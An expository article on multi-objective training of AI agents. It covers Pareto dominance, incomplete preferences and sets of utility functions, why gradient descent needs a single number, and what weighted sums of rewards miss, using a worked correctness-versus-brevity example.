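# Scalarisation and incomplete preferences in AI agents trained by gradient descent

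## What does it mean for an agent to have several objectives or incomplete preferences?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal, such as answering a question or steering a robot arm. Developers usually train agents by gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that improves a score fastest. This requires a single score, but developers nearly always want several things from an agent. Scalarisation is any rule that combines the scores for these objectives into one number. An agent might also leave some trade-offs between its goals open, in which case it has incomplete preferences, meaning that it ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Long before language models existed, the study of multiple objectives grew out of operations research, and economists and philosophers developed most of the theory of incomplete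 preferences.

Suppose the developers of a question-answering assistant care about correctness and brevity. The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to pick a response to each question. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is a number that scores what the assistant did, and the return is the reward a policy collects over a whole episode of work. Responses vary from one attempt to the next, so developers compare policies by their average return. If an episode is one question and one response, the return equals the reward.

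The developers train the assistant to achieve two objectives, correctness and brevity, each with its own reward. A developer who keeps the two rewards separate has a vector reward, written (correctness, brevity). A developer who adds them together, with or without first doubling the correctness reward, has scalarised them. Real cases often involve more than two objectives. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives for a language model. The survey also gives the example of three visual tasks that one computer vision system may have to perform together.

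Three policies will serve as the running example:

- A = (10, 0). The assistant writes long, fully worked answers and gets them right.
- B = (4, 4). The answers are fairly short and sometimes right.
- C = (0, 10). The assistant replies in a word or two and is always wrong.

### Pareto dominance

We can sometimes compare two policies without deciding how much brevity a gain in correctness is worth. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Chen and colleagues define this for losses, where smaller is better, so the inequalities are reversed for rewards. For example, B Pareto-dominates a policy with returns (3, 4), because B is equally brief and more often correct. Someone who cares only about these two objectives has no reason to choose that policy over B.

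None of the three policies dominates another. A scores 6 points higher than B on correctness and 4 points lower on brevity. B scores 4 points higher than C on correctness and 6 points lower on brevity. A therefore scores 10 points higher than C on correctness and 10 points lower on brevity.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, so A, B and C are all Pareto optimal when they are the only options. The Pareto front is the set of their return vectors: (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on which other policies are available. If the developers find a policy A+ with returns (10, 1), which is as correct as A and slightly shorter, A+ dominates A, so A is no longer Pareto optimal and (10, 0) is no longer on the front.

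Chen and colleagues also define a weaker standard, which a policy meets if no other policy beats it on every objective. The policy with returns (3, 4) meets it because B only equals that policy on brevity. Some optimisation methods guarantee only this weaker standard, so a claim of "Pareto optimal" in a paper's summary is worth checking against the theorem.

### Several objectives can still give one ranking

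An agent can have several objectives and still rank all its options. Suppose the assistant's developers count one point of correctness as worth two points of brevity. They multiply correctness by 2 and add brevity. A then scores 20, B scores 12 and C scores 10, which ranks all three. The fixed exchange rate converts either objective into the other, so the assistant can compare any two options.

The same holds for more complicated formulas. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a single utility function ranks every pair of options. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, notes that a preference with such a representation must be complete, meaning that it leaves no pair unranked, and transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good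 as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

An agent can rank all its options even without an exchange rate between its values. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls values such as liberty and equality incommensurable if they do not reduce to a common measure. It calls options such as two careers incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. The entry quotes the philosopher James Griffin's case of "trumping", in which values are incommensurable but options are still comparable. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. An assistant for which correctness trumped brevity would put A over B and B over C, and would consider brevity only to break ties. No gain in brevity would make up for a loss of correctness, but the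 assistant could still rank every pair.

An agent with a single objective can also have incomplete preferences. Leonetti describes a decision maker who is unsure of his own attitude to risk. Such a person may care only about money and still have no settled preference between a guaranteed sum and a gamble.

### Incomparable options are not equal options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferences as complete if, for any options X and Y, either X is at least as preferable as Y or Y is at least as preferable as X. If only one of these holds, the agent strictly prefers one option. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, meaning the options are exactly as good as each other for that agent. If neither holds, the options are incomparable for that agent. The completeness axiom excludes only this last case.

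Indifference and incomparability can look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent has no favourite. A small improvement tells them apart.

Suppose first that the developers weight correctness by 2 and brevity by 3. Then A scores 20 and B scores 8 + 12 = 20, so the assistant is indifferent between them. A+ = (10, 1) scores 23, so the assistant prefers it to B. Any improvement to A, however slight, would break the tie, because whatever is better than A must also be better than anything exactly as good as A.

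If the assistant ranks policies by Pareto dominance alone, without weights, A and B are unranked. A+ is better than A but still unranked against B, which leads it on brevity by 4 to 1. A and B therefore cannot be equal. If unranked policies were equal, A and A+ would both be equal to B, and so to each other, but A+ is better than A. The gap can be measured, since A's brevity has to rise from 0 to 4 before the improved policy dominates B.

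Philosophers also use this test to argue that people find some options incomparable, but that inference is less secure. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the words "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". Perhaps one career is better than the other, but "better than" is too vague to settle which. The objection doesn't apply to Pareto dominance over recorded returns, because the definition fixes exactly which pairs it ranks. But it is a serious objection when a human rater hesitates between two chatbot answers, because either incomparability or vagueness could explain the hesitation.

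Developers commonly show people two responses from a language model, ask which is better, and train a reward model on the choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that this procedure usually forces an answer, and so assumes that the person's preferences are complete. A person who finds the responses incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Using a formal model of a human and an assistant, they prove that this person will look like someone who reasons imperfectly to a system learning from the choices.

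### Should preferences be complete?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was appropriate or even convenient (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). The economist Robert Aumann thought all the theory's axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefers the gamble when the chances are swapped. The person makes no obvious mistake in declining to name the exact chances at which the cocoa and the gamble are equal.

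According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent makes and does not require it to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists still ask that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the missing comparisons can be filled in without violating the other requirements, transitivity in particular. Pareto dominance over A, B, C and A+ meets this condition, because using the weights 2 and 1 supplies every missing comparison and keeps A+ above A. Whether an agent that leaves its gaps unfilled will make mistakes that leave it worse off over a series of choices is a separate dispute.

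### A set of utility functions

If one utility function always gives a complete ranking, an incomplete preference needs some other mathematical form. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without the assumption that an agent can compare any two alternatives. He still looked for a single function. It gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but the inference does not run backwards: a higher number may reflect a preference or may fall on a pair that the agent never ranked. As McCarthy and colleagues put it, such a function does not fully characterise an incomplete preference. (Anyone who relies on the details of the 1962 paper should also read the note under the same title in which Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated, and gave conditions under which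 it holds.)

Later work replaced the single function with a set. The central result is due to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with given probabilities. Let U be a set of utility functions, and let E_p[u] be the average value of the function u under lottery p. The agent finds p at least as good as q exactly when

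E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The agent prefers one lottery to another when every function ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it strictly higher. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the pair stays unranked. Leonetti interprets the set of functions as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking, and the agent's incomplete ranking consists of the comparisons on which they all agree.

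A preference has this form under three conditions:

- It is transitive, and it counts every option as at least as good as itself.
- It satisfies independence: if p is at least as good as q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves that ranking intact, and the inference also runs in reverse.
- It is continuous, so that a ranking which holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

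These are the standard axioms of expected utility without completeness. The theorem also needs a technical assumption about the range of outcomes. Dubra and colleagues proved it for outcomes that form a compact metric space. For lotteries with finitely many possible results, Leonetti shows that an analogous theorem holds whenever the set of outcomes is finite or countable, and that it fails for larger sets. An assistant with finitely many possible responses meets Leonetti's condition.

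In the running example, U can consist of two functions, the correctness score and the brevity score. Both rank A+ at least as high as A, but they rank A, B and C in opposite orders. Requiring both functions to rank one option at least as high as another amounts to Pareto dominance over average returns.

B is Pareto optimal among the three policies, but not if the assistant can also choose between policies by lottery. An assistant that tosses a coin for each question, and follows A on heads and C on tails, has average returns of (5, 5), which both functions rank above B.

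The set U is not unique, because some changes to it leave every comparison between options the same. We can multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include a weighted sum of functions already in the set. If p is at least as good as q on correctness and on brevity, it is also at least as good on 2 × correctness + 3 × brevity, or on any other sum with weights of zero or more. So U could equally well contain every such weighted sum, and Pareto dominance consists of the comparisons that hold under all of them.

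The correctness score taken alone gives A and A+ the same 10 points, although A+ is better. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, observes that the 2004 theorem typically yields some functions that, like this one, do not respect the agent's strict preferences. In the example, we can fix this by keeping only the sums that give both objectives a positive weight, so that every function in the set puts A+ above A.

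A set of utility functions suits an agent with unsettled tastes, but other theories model incompleteness differently. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes one model that gives each option an interval of utilities instead of a single value, and another that pairs utilities with probabilities, for agents unsure of both the facts and what they want.

### What a single utility function adds

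Picking one function from the set gives a ranking for every pair of options that the set left unranked. The table shows three choices of weights and the resulting scores.

| Weight on correctness : brevity | A | A+ | B | C | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 20 | 21 | 12 | 10 | A+, A, B, C |
| 2 : 3 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 30 | C, A+, then A and B level |
| 1 : 3 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 30 | C, B, A+, A |

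A+ ranks above A in all three rows, but no other pair has the same order in all three. A ranks above B only if the weight on correctness is more than two thirds of the weight on brevity. Developers cannot learn this exchange rate from the two reward scores, however many responses they score. Somebody has to supply it, and different people will have reason to supply different rates. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest that harmlessness and safety might matter most in a customer service application, while reasoning and factual accuracy might come first in an educational tool.

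The single number also hides whether a ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 2 and 1, A+ beats A by 21 to 20 and A beats B by 20 to 12. Both objectives agree on the first comparison, but the second result depends entirely on the choice of weights. Someone who sees only the totals would probably guess the reverse, because the second margin is larger.

In exchange, a single function lets the agent choose between options that the full set of functions leaves unranked. If an agent with the full set is offered A, B and C, none of the three beats another, so its preferences give it no grounds for choosing among them. It needs a further rule, such as choosing at random, keeping to a default or asking a person. An agent with one function picks the option with the highest score and needs a further rule only for exact ties.

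## Why does gradient-based learning need a single number?

An agent that must pick one of A, B and C needs some way to settle trade-offs, and the procedure that trains the agent needs one at every step. A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and each training step moves all of them together in one direction. If one direction would improve correctness and another would improve brevity, the step can still follow only one direction.

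### From one loss to several

Let θ be the list of n parameters and f(θ) a loss, where smaller is better. The gradient ∇f(θ) is a list of n numbers, one for each parameter, showing how fast f rises as that parameter rises. Taken together they point in the direction in which f rises fastest, so gradient descent goes the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇f(θ)

Here η is a small positive number, the step size. For a reward, the minus sign becomes a plus.

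The gradient also gives an estimate of how much any other small step d would change f. To first order, the change is the dot product ∇f · d, the sum of each entry of the gradient times the matching entry of d. This approximation improves as the step shrinks.

With m losses there are m gradients, which form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Multiplying J by a step d gives m numbers, the predicted change in each loss, but d itself is a single list of n numbers. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) uses the name aggregator for any rule that turns the Jacobian into one update. With a single loss, the Jacobian has only one row, and the update can follow it directly.

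With two or more objectives, the direction of fastest improvement is no longer well defined. Suppose one step would change two rewards by (+2, −1) and another of the same length would change them by (−1, +2). Pareto dominance does not rank these steps, just as it did not rank A and B.

### What a gradient costs

The simplest way to find a gradient is to nudge each parameter in turn and see how the loss changes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) notes that for n parameters this takes n + 1 evaluations of the function and gives only an approximate answer. A model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion evaluations for every training step.

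Backpropagation avoids this. It first runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results. Then it works backwards from the output to the parameters, using the chain rule to find how sensitive the output is to each intermediate result. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), finding the whole gradient of one output takes less than 6 times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically 2 to 3 times as much, however many parameters there are. In a timing test on a 50-variable function from physics, backpropagation took about 2 times as long as evaluating the function, and nudging took about 29 times as long. Backpropagation needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results for the backward pass.

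The backward pass needs a starting value for each output. With one output, that value is 1. With m outputs, the pass returns the sum of the m gradients, each multiplied by its starting value. Starting from (2, 1) gives 2∇f₁ + ∇f₂, which is the gradient of the single loss 2f₁ + f₂. Starting from (1, 0) gives ∇f₁ alone, which is the first row of the Jacobian. Each pass therefore gives one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and computing the full Jacobian takes m passes.

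If the weights are chosen in advance, each training step needs only one backward pass, however many objectives there are. A method that inspects the separate gradients before choosing its weights needs one pass per objective. In *PSMGD*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2024) observed that the weights change little over short intervals, so they recompute them only every R steps and reuse them in between. With m objectives, this averages (m + R − 1)/R passes per step. For three objectives and R = 4, the average is 1.5, compared with 3 when the weights are recomputed at every step.

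Using a single number saves computation, but it isn't strictly necessary. Developers with a handful of objectives can run a few more backward passes if the separate gradients are worth the extra computation.

### Learning from a reward that has no gradient

Backpropagation needs a function it can differentiate, and many rewards are not differentiable. A program that checks an answer may return 1 for right and 0 for wrong, with no formula connecting that result to the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probability of the response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general derivation, which takes four steps for one question and one response. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and R(y) the reward for it.

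1. The average reward is Σ π(y)R(y), summed over all possible responses.
2. The parameters affect the probabilities but not the reward that a given response earns. The gradient of the average is therefore Σ R(y)∇π(y).
3. No one can add up this sum over every possible response. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), so the sum equals Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y).
4. This is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over responses that the model itself produces. Developers can estimate it by sampling some responses and taking the mean.

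The reward is a number that multiplies the gradient of the sampled response's log-probability. The calculation doesn't differentiate the reward, so it can come from a checking program, a human rater or another model. The log-probability is also easy to compute, because a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

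If all the rewards are positive, this formula pushes up the probability of every sampled response, good or bad, by differing amounts. The estimates are then very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the model's average reward on that question. The difference is the advantage:

advantage = reward of the sampled response − baseline

If the assistant averages 6 on a question, a response that scores 9 has an advantage of 3 and the update makes it more likely, while a response that scores 4 has an advantage of −2 and becomes less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same constant still gives a sum of zero.

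In tasks with many actions, Shen and colleagues define the advantage of an action as the average return after taking it, minus the average return from the same situation when the policy chooses what to do.

### Adding rewards and adding gradients

Suppose the assistant has two rewards, with advantages a₁ and a₂ for each sampled response. The gradient for each reward is g₁ = E[a₁∇log π] or g₂ = E[a₂∇log π], where E is the average over sampled responses. For fixed weights w₁ and w₂,

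w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = E[(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂)∇log π].

Developers can compute a gradient for each reward and then add the gradients, or add the rewards first and compute one gradient. Both methods give the same result because an average of sums is the sum of the averages. With weights of 2 and 1, a response with advantages (3, −1) gets a multiplier of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 either way. Combining gradients with fixed weights is therefore equivalent to linear scalarisation, but it takes more computation.

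The equality can fail if a non-linear operation comes between the rewards and the update, as in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO reuses the same samples for several updates, so it limits how far each update can move the policy. Shen and colleagues describe the rule in terms of the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio rises above an upper limit, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once the ratio falls below a lower limit.

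With PPO-style clipping, the same rewards, weights and samples can produce different updates depending on whether developers add the rewards before or after clipping. Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is 1.3. The token's advantage is +2 for correctness and −1 for brevity, and the two rewards have equal weight. If developers add the rewards first, the advantage is +1. A positive advantage has no effect once the ratio is above 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the update. If they clip each reward's term separately, correctness still contributes nothing, but brevity pushes the token's probability down, because a negative advantage is clipped only when the ratio is below 0.8.

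Normalisation causes a similar mismatch. Many language-model training methods divide advantages by a standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum is generally not the sum of the standard deviations.

### When the gradients conflict

Even when the two orders of adding agree, the result can set one objective back. Consider a model with only two parameters and two rewards, whose gradients are

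g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1).

The dot product of the two gradients is −2, so they conflict, meaning that a step along either one lowers the other reward. Their mean is (−0.5, 0.5), and its dot product with g₁ is −0.5. To first order, updating along the mean therefore lowers the first reward by 0.5 per unit of step size, while the second reward rises by 1.5. The second gradient outweighs the first in the average because it is longer.

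Other weights give other outcomes. The last two columns show the first-order change in each reward per unit of step size.

| Weights on g₁ and g₂ | Update | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.7, 0.1) | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Both rewards rise only if the weight on g₁ is between 2 and 2.5 times the weight on g₂. That range depends on the two gradients, which generally change as the parameters move. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that raise both rewards at the start of training may not do so a thousand steps later.

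### One direction per step, but not one fixed objective

Each step needs one direction, but training as a whole doesn't need one fixed objective. The weights can change from step to step.

Any useful update still amounts to a choice of weights for that step. Quinton and Rey split an update into a weighted sum of the gradients and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part changes no objective to first order, so dropping it loses nothing to that order. Once the weights are known, the step is the same as an ordinary gradient step on one weighted sum of the objectives, with the weights held constant. Nearly all the aggregators they compare produce weighted sums of the gradients. The exception, GradDrop, discards individual entries of the gradients, so its update may not be a weighted sum of them.

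Some methods adjust the weights without using the separate gradients. Chen and colleagues describe one, Dynamic Weight Average, which compares each objective's loss at the last two steps and gives more weight to the objective that is improving more slowly. If one loss has just fallen to 0.9 of its previous value and another to 0.5, their weights are about 1.2 and 0.8 with the method's temperature set to 1. At the next step, the second objective may get the larger weight.

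If the weights stay fixed, training follows the gradient of one function, the weighted sum. If they vary with the parameters, the updates may not be the gradient of any function. For a smooth function of two parameters, the slope in the first direction changes with the second parameter at the same rate as the slope in the second direction changes with the first. If the corresponding rates for the updates differ, the updates are not the gradient of any such function.

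For example, let the first reward equal the parameter θ₁ and the second equal θ₂, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first reward has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of θ₁, the update is (1, θ₁). Its first entry changes with θ₂ at a rate of 0, and its second changes with θ₁ at a rate of 1. These rates differ, so the test fails.

No function has the gradient (1, θ₁). If one did, its value would rise by 1 + 2 = 3 between (1, 1) and (2, 2) if we moved right and then up, but by 1 + 1 = 2 if we moved up and then right. The function would then need two different values at (2, 2), which is impossible.

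Training that fails this test can still make progress, as in that example, where both rewards rise at every step. But varying the weights can also lead training in a circle. Suppose three rewards have constant gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and all the weight is on the first reward at the point (0, 0), on the second at (1, 0) and on the third at (1, 1). With a step size of 1, three steps bring the parameters back to (0, 0). No function can rise at every step, because its value at (0, 0) would have to be greater than itself.

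Even with a single reward, an update may not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, studied policy-gradient methods for tasks with many steps, where a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Many implementations omit this factor from one part of the formula. The resulting update weights each situation by an amount that depends on how often the policy reaches it, and therefore on the parameters. For a task with two parameters, Nota and Thomas proved that whenever the discount factor is below 1, the first component of the update changes with the second parameter at a different rate than the second component changes with the first, at every parameter setting. In another task, the exact average updates drove the policy towards the lowest possible return, whether or not the return was discounted.

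An update rule can work without following the gradient of any single function. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward, does not generally follow a gradient, yet it converges under known conditions when the estimates are linear in the parameters. A method that varies the weights on its objectives therefore needs its own proof or evidence that it reaches a good solution, because the usual guarantees for gradient descent on one function do not apply.

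### Searching without gradients

Some methods do not use gradients. The simplest makes a random change to the parameters, compares the new model with the old one and keeps whichever is better. It needs only the comparison, with no numerical score. The comparison could use Pareto dominance, but the search would need another rule for pairs that Pareto dominance does not rank.

Searching without gradients is difficult because there are so many possible directions. With n parameters, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/n, so in a large network almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the direction of fastest improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that population-based search, which tries many candidates at once, works poorly on deep networks and may fail to converge.

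Results with evolution strategies suggest that conclusion is too strong for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. An evolution strategy tries random changes to the model's parameters, scores each one and moves the parameters towards the changes that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters, adjusting all of them and using only 30 random changes per step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent accuracy. The best policy-gradient run reached 55.1 per cent, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned the policy-gradient settings separately for each model.

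Training from scratch seems to need far more samples. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, greatly reduced the computation needed to evaluate the random changes by giving them a simpler matrix structure. They trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that large populations were necessary. They also proved that, for a broad class of objectives, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows, if the random changes are small enough.

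Neither experiment shows that comparisons alone are enough to train a large model, because both methods multiply each random change by a numerical score. Qiu and colleagues mention, but did not use, a common variant that replaces the scores with ranks. This variant needs only an ordering of the candidates, but the ordering must be complete, and Pareto dominance often leaves candidates unranked relative to each other.

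## What does a weighted sum of rewards find, and what does it miss?

The most common way to rank options that Pareto dominance leaves unranked is to add up their rewards. Linear scalarisation multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and sums the results:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₘrₘ

The weights are zero or more. Developers often scale them to sum to one, which doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the "dominant practical workaround" for training language models on several rewards. The simplest version gives every objective the same weight, but Chen and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor results on some tasks.

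### Positive weights give a Pareto-optimal policy

If every weight is positive, any policy X with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy Y dominated X. Y would then score at least as high as X on every objective and higher on at least one. Because every weight is positive, Y would also have a higher weighted sum, which is impossible because X has the highest.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. A and A+ tie when scored on correctness alone, so training may settle on A even though A+ dominates it. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) notes that weights of zero or more guarantee only the weaker standard, under which no other policy is better on every objective.

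Developers can give an objective a negative weight by accident when they train on estimated rewards. For example, if the estimate of correctness also penalises brevity a little, the total may put a negative weight on true brevity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) bounds the damage. Suppose the effective weights sum to one, only one is negative, at −η, and no objective varies by more than B between policies. Then no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than ηB/(1 + η) on every objective at once. If B is 10 and η is 0.1, that limit is about 0.9 points.

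### Why no weights select B

With positive weights, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may not have the highest sum under any weights. Let w be the weight on correctness and 1 − w the weight on brevity. A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The scores of A and C add up to 10, so the higher of the two is always at least 5, and no weights select B.

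We can see the reason by plotting correctness on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose tilt depends on the weights. As the sum rises, the line moves up and to the right without changing its tilt. The winning policy is the last one the line touches. B lies in a dent, below the straight line between A and C, so whatever the weights, the moving line passes B before it reaches A, C or both. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for any number of objectives, with a hyperplane in place of the line. Chen and colleagues add that if the whole front curves inward, a weighted sum finds only its endpoints.

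A balanced policy has to lie beyond the line between A and C to be selected. If the developers improved B to (6, 6), it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on a task with a front of this shape. An agent steers a submarine towards treasure in as few steps as possible, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. They trained the agent with 11 weightings, spaced 0.1 apart, and averaged the results over ten trials. They also tested a non-linear formula and a second, larger task. They concluded that scalarised learners favoured some regions of the front and often failed to keep good solutions they had found during training.

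### Randomising removes the dent

The dent disappears if the assistant can randomise. The earlier coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5), which dominates B, and a biased coin can produce any other point on the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). But no single answer from the coin toss scores (5, 5), because each is either correct and long or wrong and short. A developer who needs every answer to be fairly short and sometimes right would still prefer B.

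Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for tasks with many steps, finitely many states and actions, and rewards that count for less the later they arrive. If the policy chooses each action with a probability that depends only on the current state, the set of achievable expected returns is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that these sets were irregular in shape.

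One way to prove this uses the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking each action in each state:

1. The expected return on each objective is a weighted sum of these shares, with the rewards as the weights, multiplied by a constant.
2. A set of shares is achievable if it satisfies certain linear equations, which make the time spent in each state match the time that comes from starting there or arriving from elsewhere.
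3. If two sets of shares satisfy linear equations, so does their average.
4. A policy can produce that average by choosing each action, in each state, in proportion to its share.

Any point on the line segment between two achievable returns is therefore also achievable, so the set of achievable returns is convex. Lu, Herman and Yu conclude from this that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards.

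### Corners and flat stretches

Those weights may be impossible to use in practice. The front of a finite task is made of flat pieces that meet at corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when tasks are judged by their average cost per step, a corner is always among the best solutions to a weighted sum. The policy needs to randomise in at most one state to reach a point on an edge between two corners.

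In the running example, the corners are A and C. With a weight of 0.51 on correctness, A beats C by 5.1 to 4.9. With a weight of 0.49, C beats A by the same margin. A change of 0.02 in the weight turns an assistant that writes long, correct answers into one whose answers are a word or two long and always wrong. At exactly 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so the weighted sum ranks them equally. Developers who want (5, 5) can therefore set the weight to 0.5 and still get (10, 0).

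Lu, Herman and Yu give an example with two states and two actions in each. Working out the returns from the first state gives three Pareto-optimal corners: (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). As the weight on the first reward rises from 0 to 1, the best policy jumps from the first corner to the second at 1/6, and from the second to the third at 1/2. The mixtures on the edges between these corners are also Pareto optimal, but all the mixtures on an edge maximise the weighted sum at the same single weight and at no other.

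Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a constant α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions. Suppose the assistant can choose only between A and C, and picks A with probability p. The best p then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = exp((20w − 10)/α).

The table compares the average returns with and without the bonus, for α = 1.

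| Weight on correctness | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | (0, 10) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| 0.50 | any mixture of A and C | (5, 5) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (5.5, 4.5) |

With the bonus, each weight has one best policy, and a small change in the weight makes a small change in the result. Lu, Herman and Yu built a learning algorithm on this idea and tested it on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each. The algorithm earned more reward than two earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied less between seeds. However, the bonus pulls the policy away from the one that would be best for the rewards alone. On one of the robots, the largest α they tried lowered the final performance.

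Language-model training often includes a term with a similar effect, a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show in *SURF* that with this penalty each weight has a unique best policy, which changes continuously with the weight. They count the penalty as part of each objective, so varying the weights reaches every part of the front of the penalised objectives. That front may differ from the front of the original rewards.

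### When the model cannot represent every mixture

The convexity proof assumes that the policy can set its probabilities in each state independently. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. The network may therefore be unable to produce some mixtures of policies, and the set of rewards it can achieve can again be non-convex.

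A weighted sum of rewards misses part of the Pareto front only if the set of achievable returns has a dent in it. Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are bound to fail for language models because the relation between parameters and objectives is highly non-convex, but that doesn't show that the set of returns has such a dent. The problem that Jiang and colleagues study is also non-convex in the policy, yet weights can reach its whole front.

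Hu and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens in a simple network. The network has two linear layers with q hidden units between them, and it predicts k quantities from the same inputs. Each prediction is a separate task, with squared error as its loss. If q is at least k, the network can reach the lowest possible loss on every task at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. With fewer hidden units, improving on one task can mean doing worse on another.

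Hu and colleagues solved the two extreme cases. With one hidden unit, weights can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' best linear predictions can remove every negative correlation between tasks. With k − 1 hidden units, weights can reach the whole front if sign flips can remove every negative entry from the inverse of the matrix of inner products between the predictions. Hu and colleagues proved that both conditions are sufficient and, under further assumptions about the front, necessary. For three tasks, both conditions are necessary without those assumptions.

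Three tasks that are all negatively correlated with one another fail the condition for one hidden unit. Flipping the sign of one task makes it positively correlated with the other two, but those two are still negatively correlated with each other. Flipping two leaves that pair negatively correlated, and flipping all three leaves every correlation negative. If the best predictions point in random directions, the probability of meeting the condition falls exponentially with the number of tasks.

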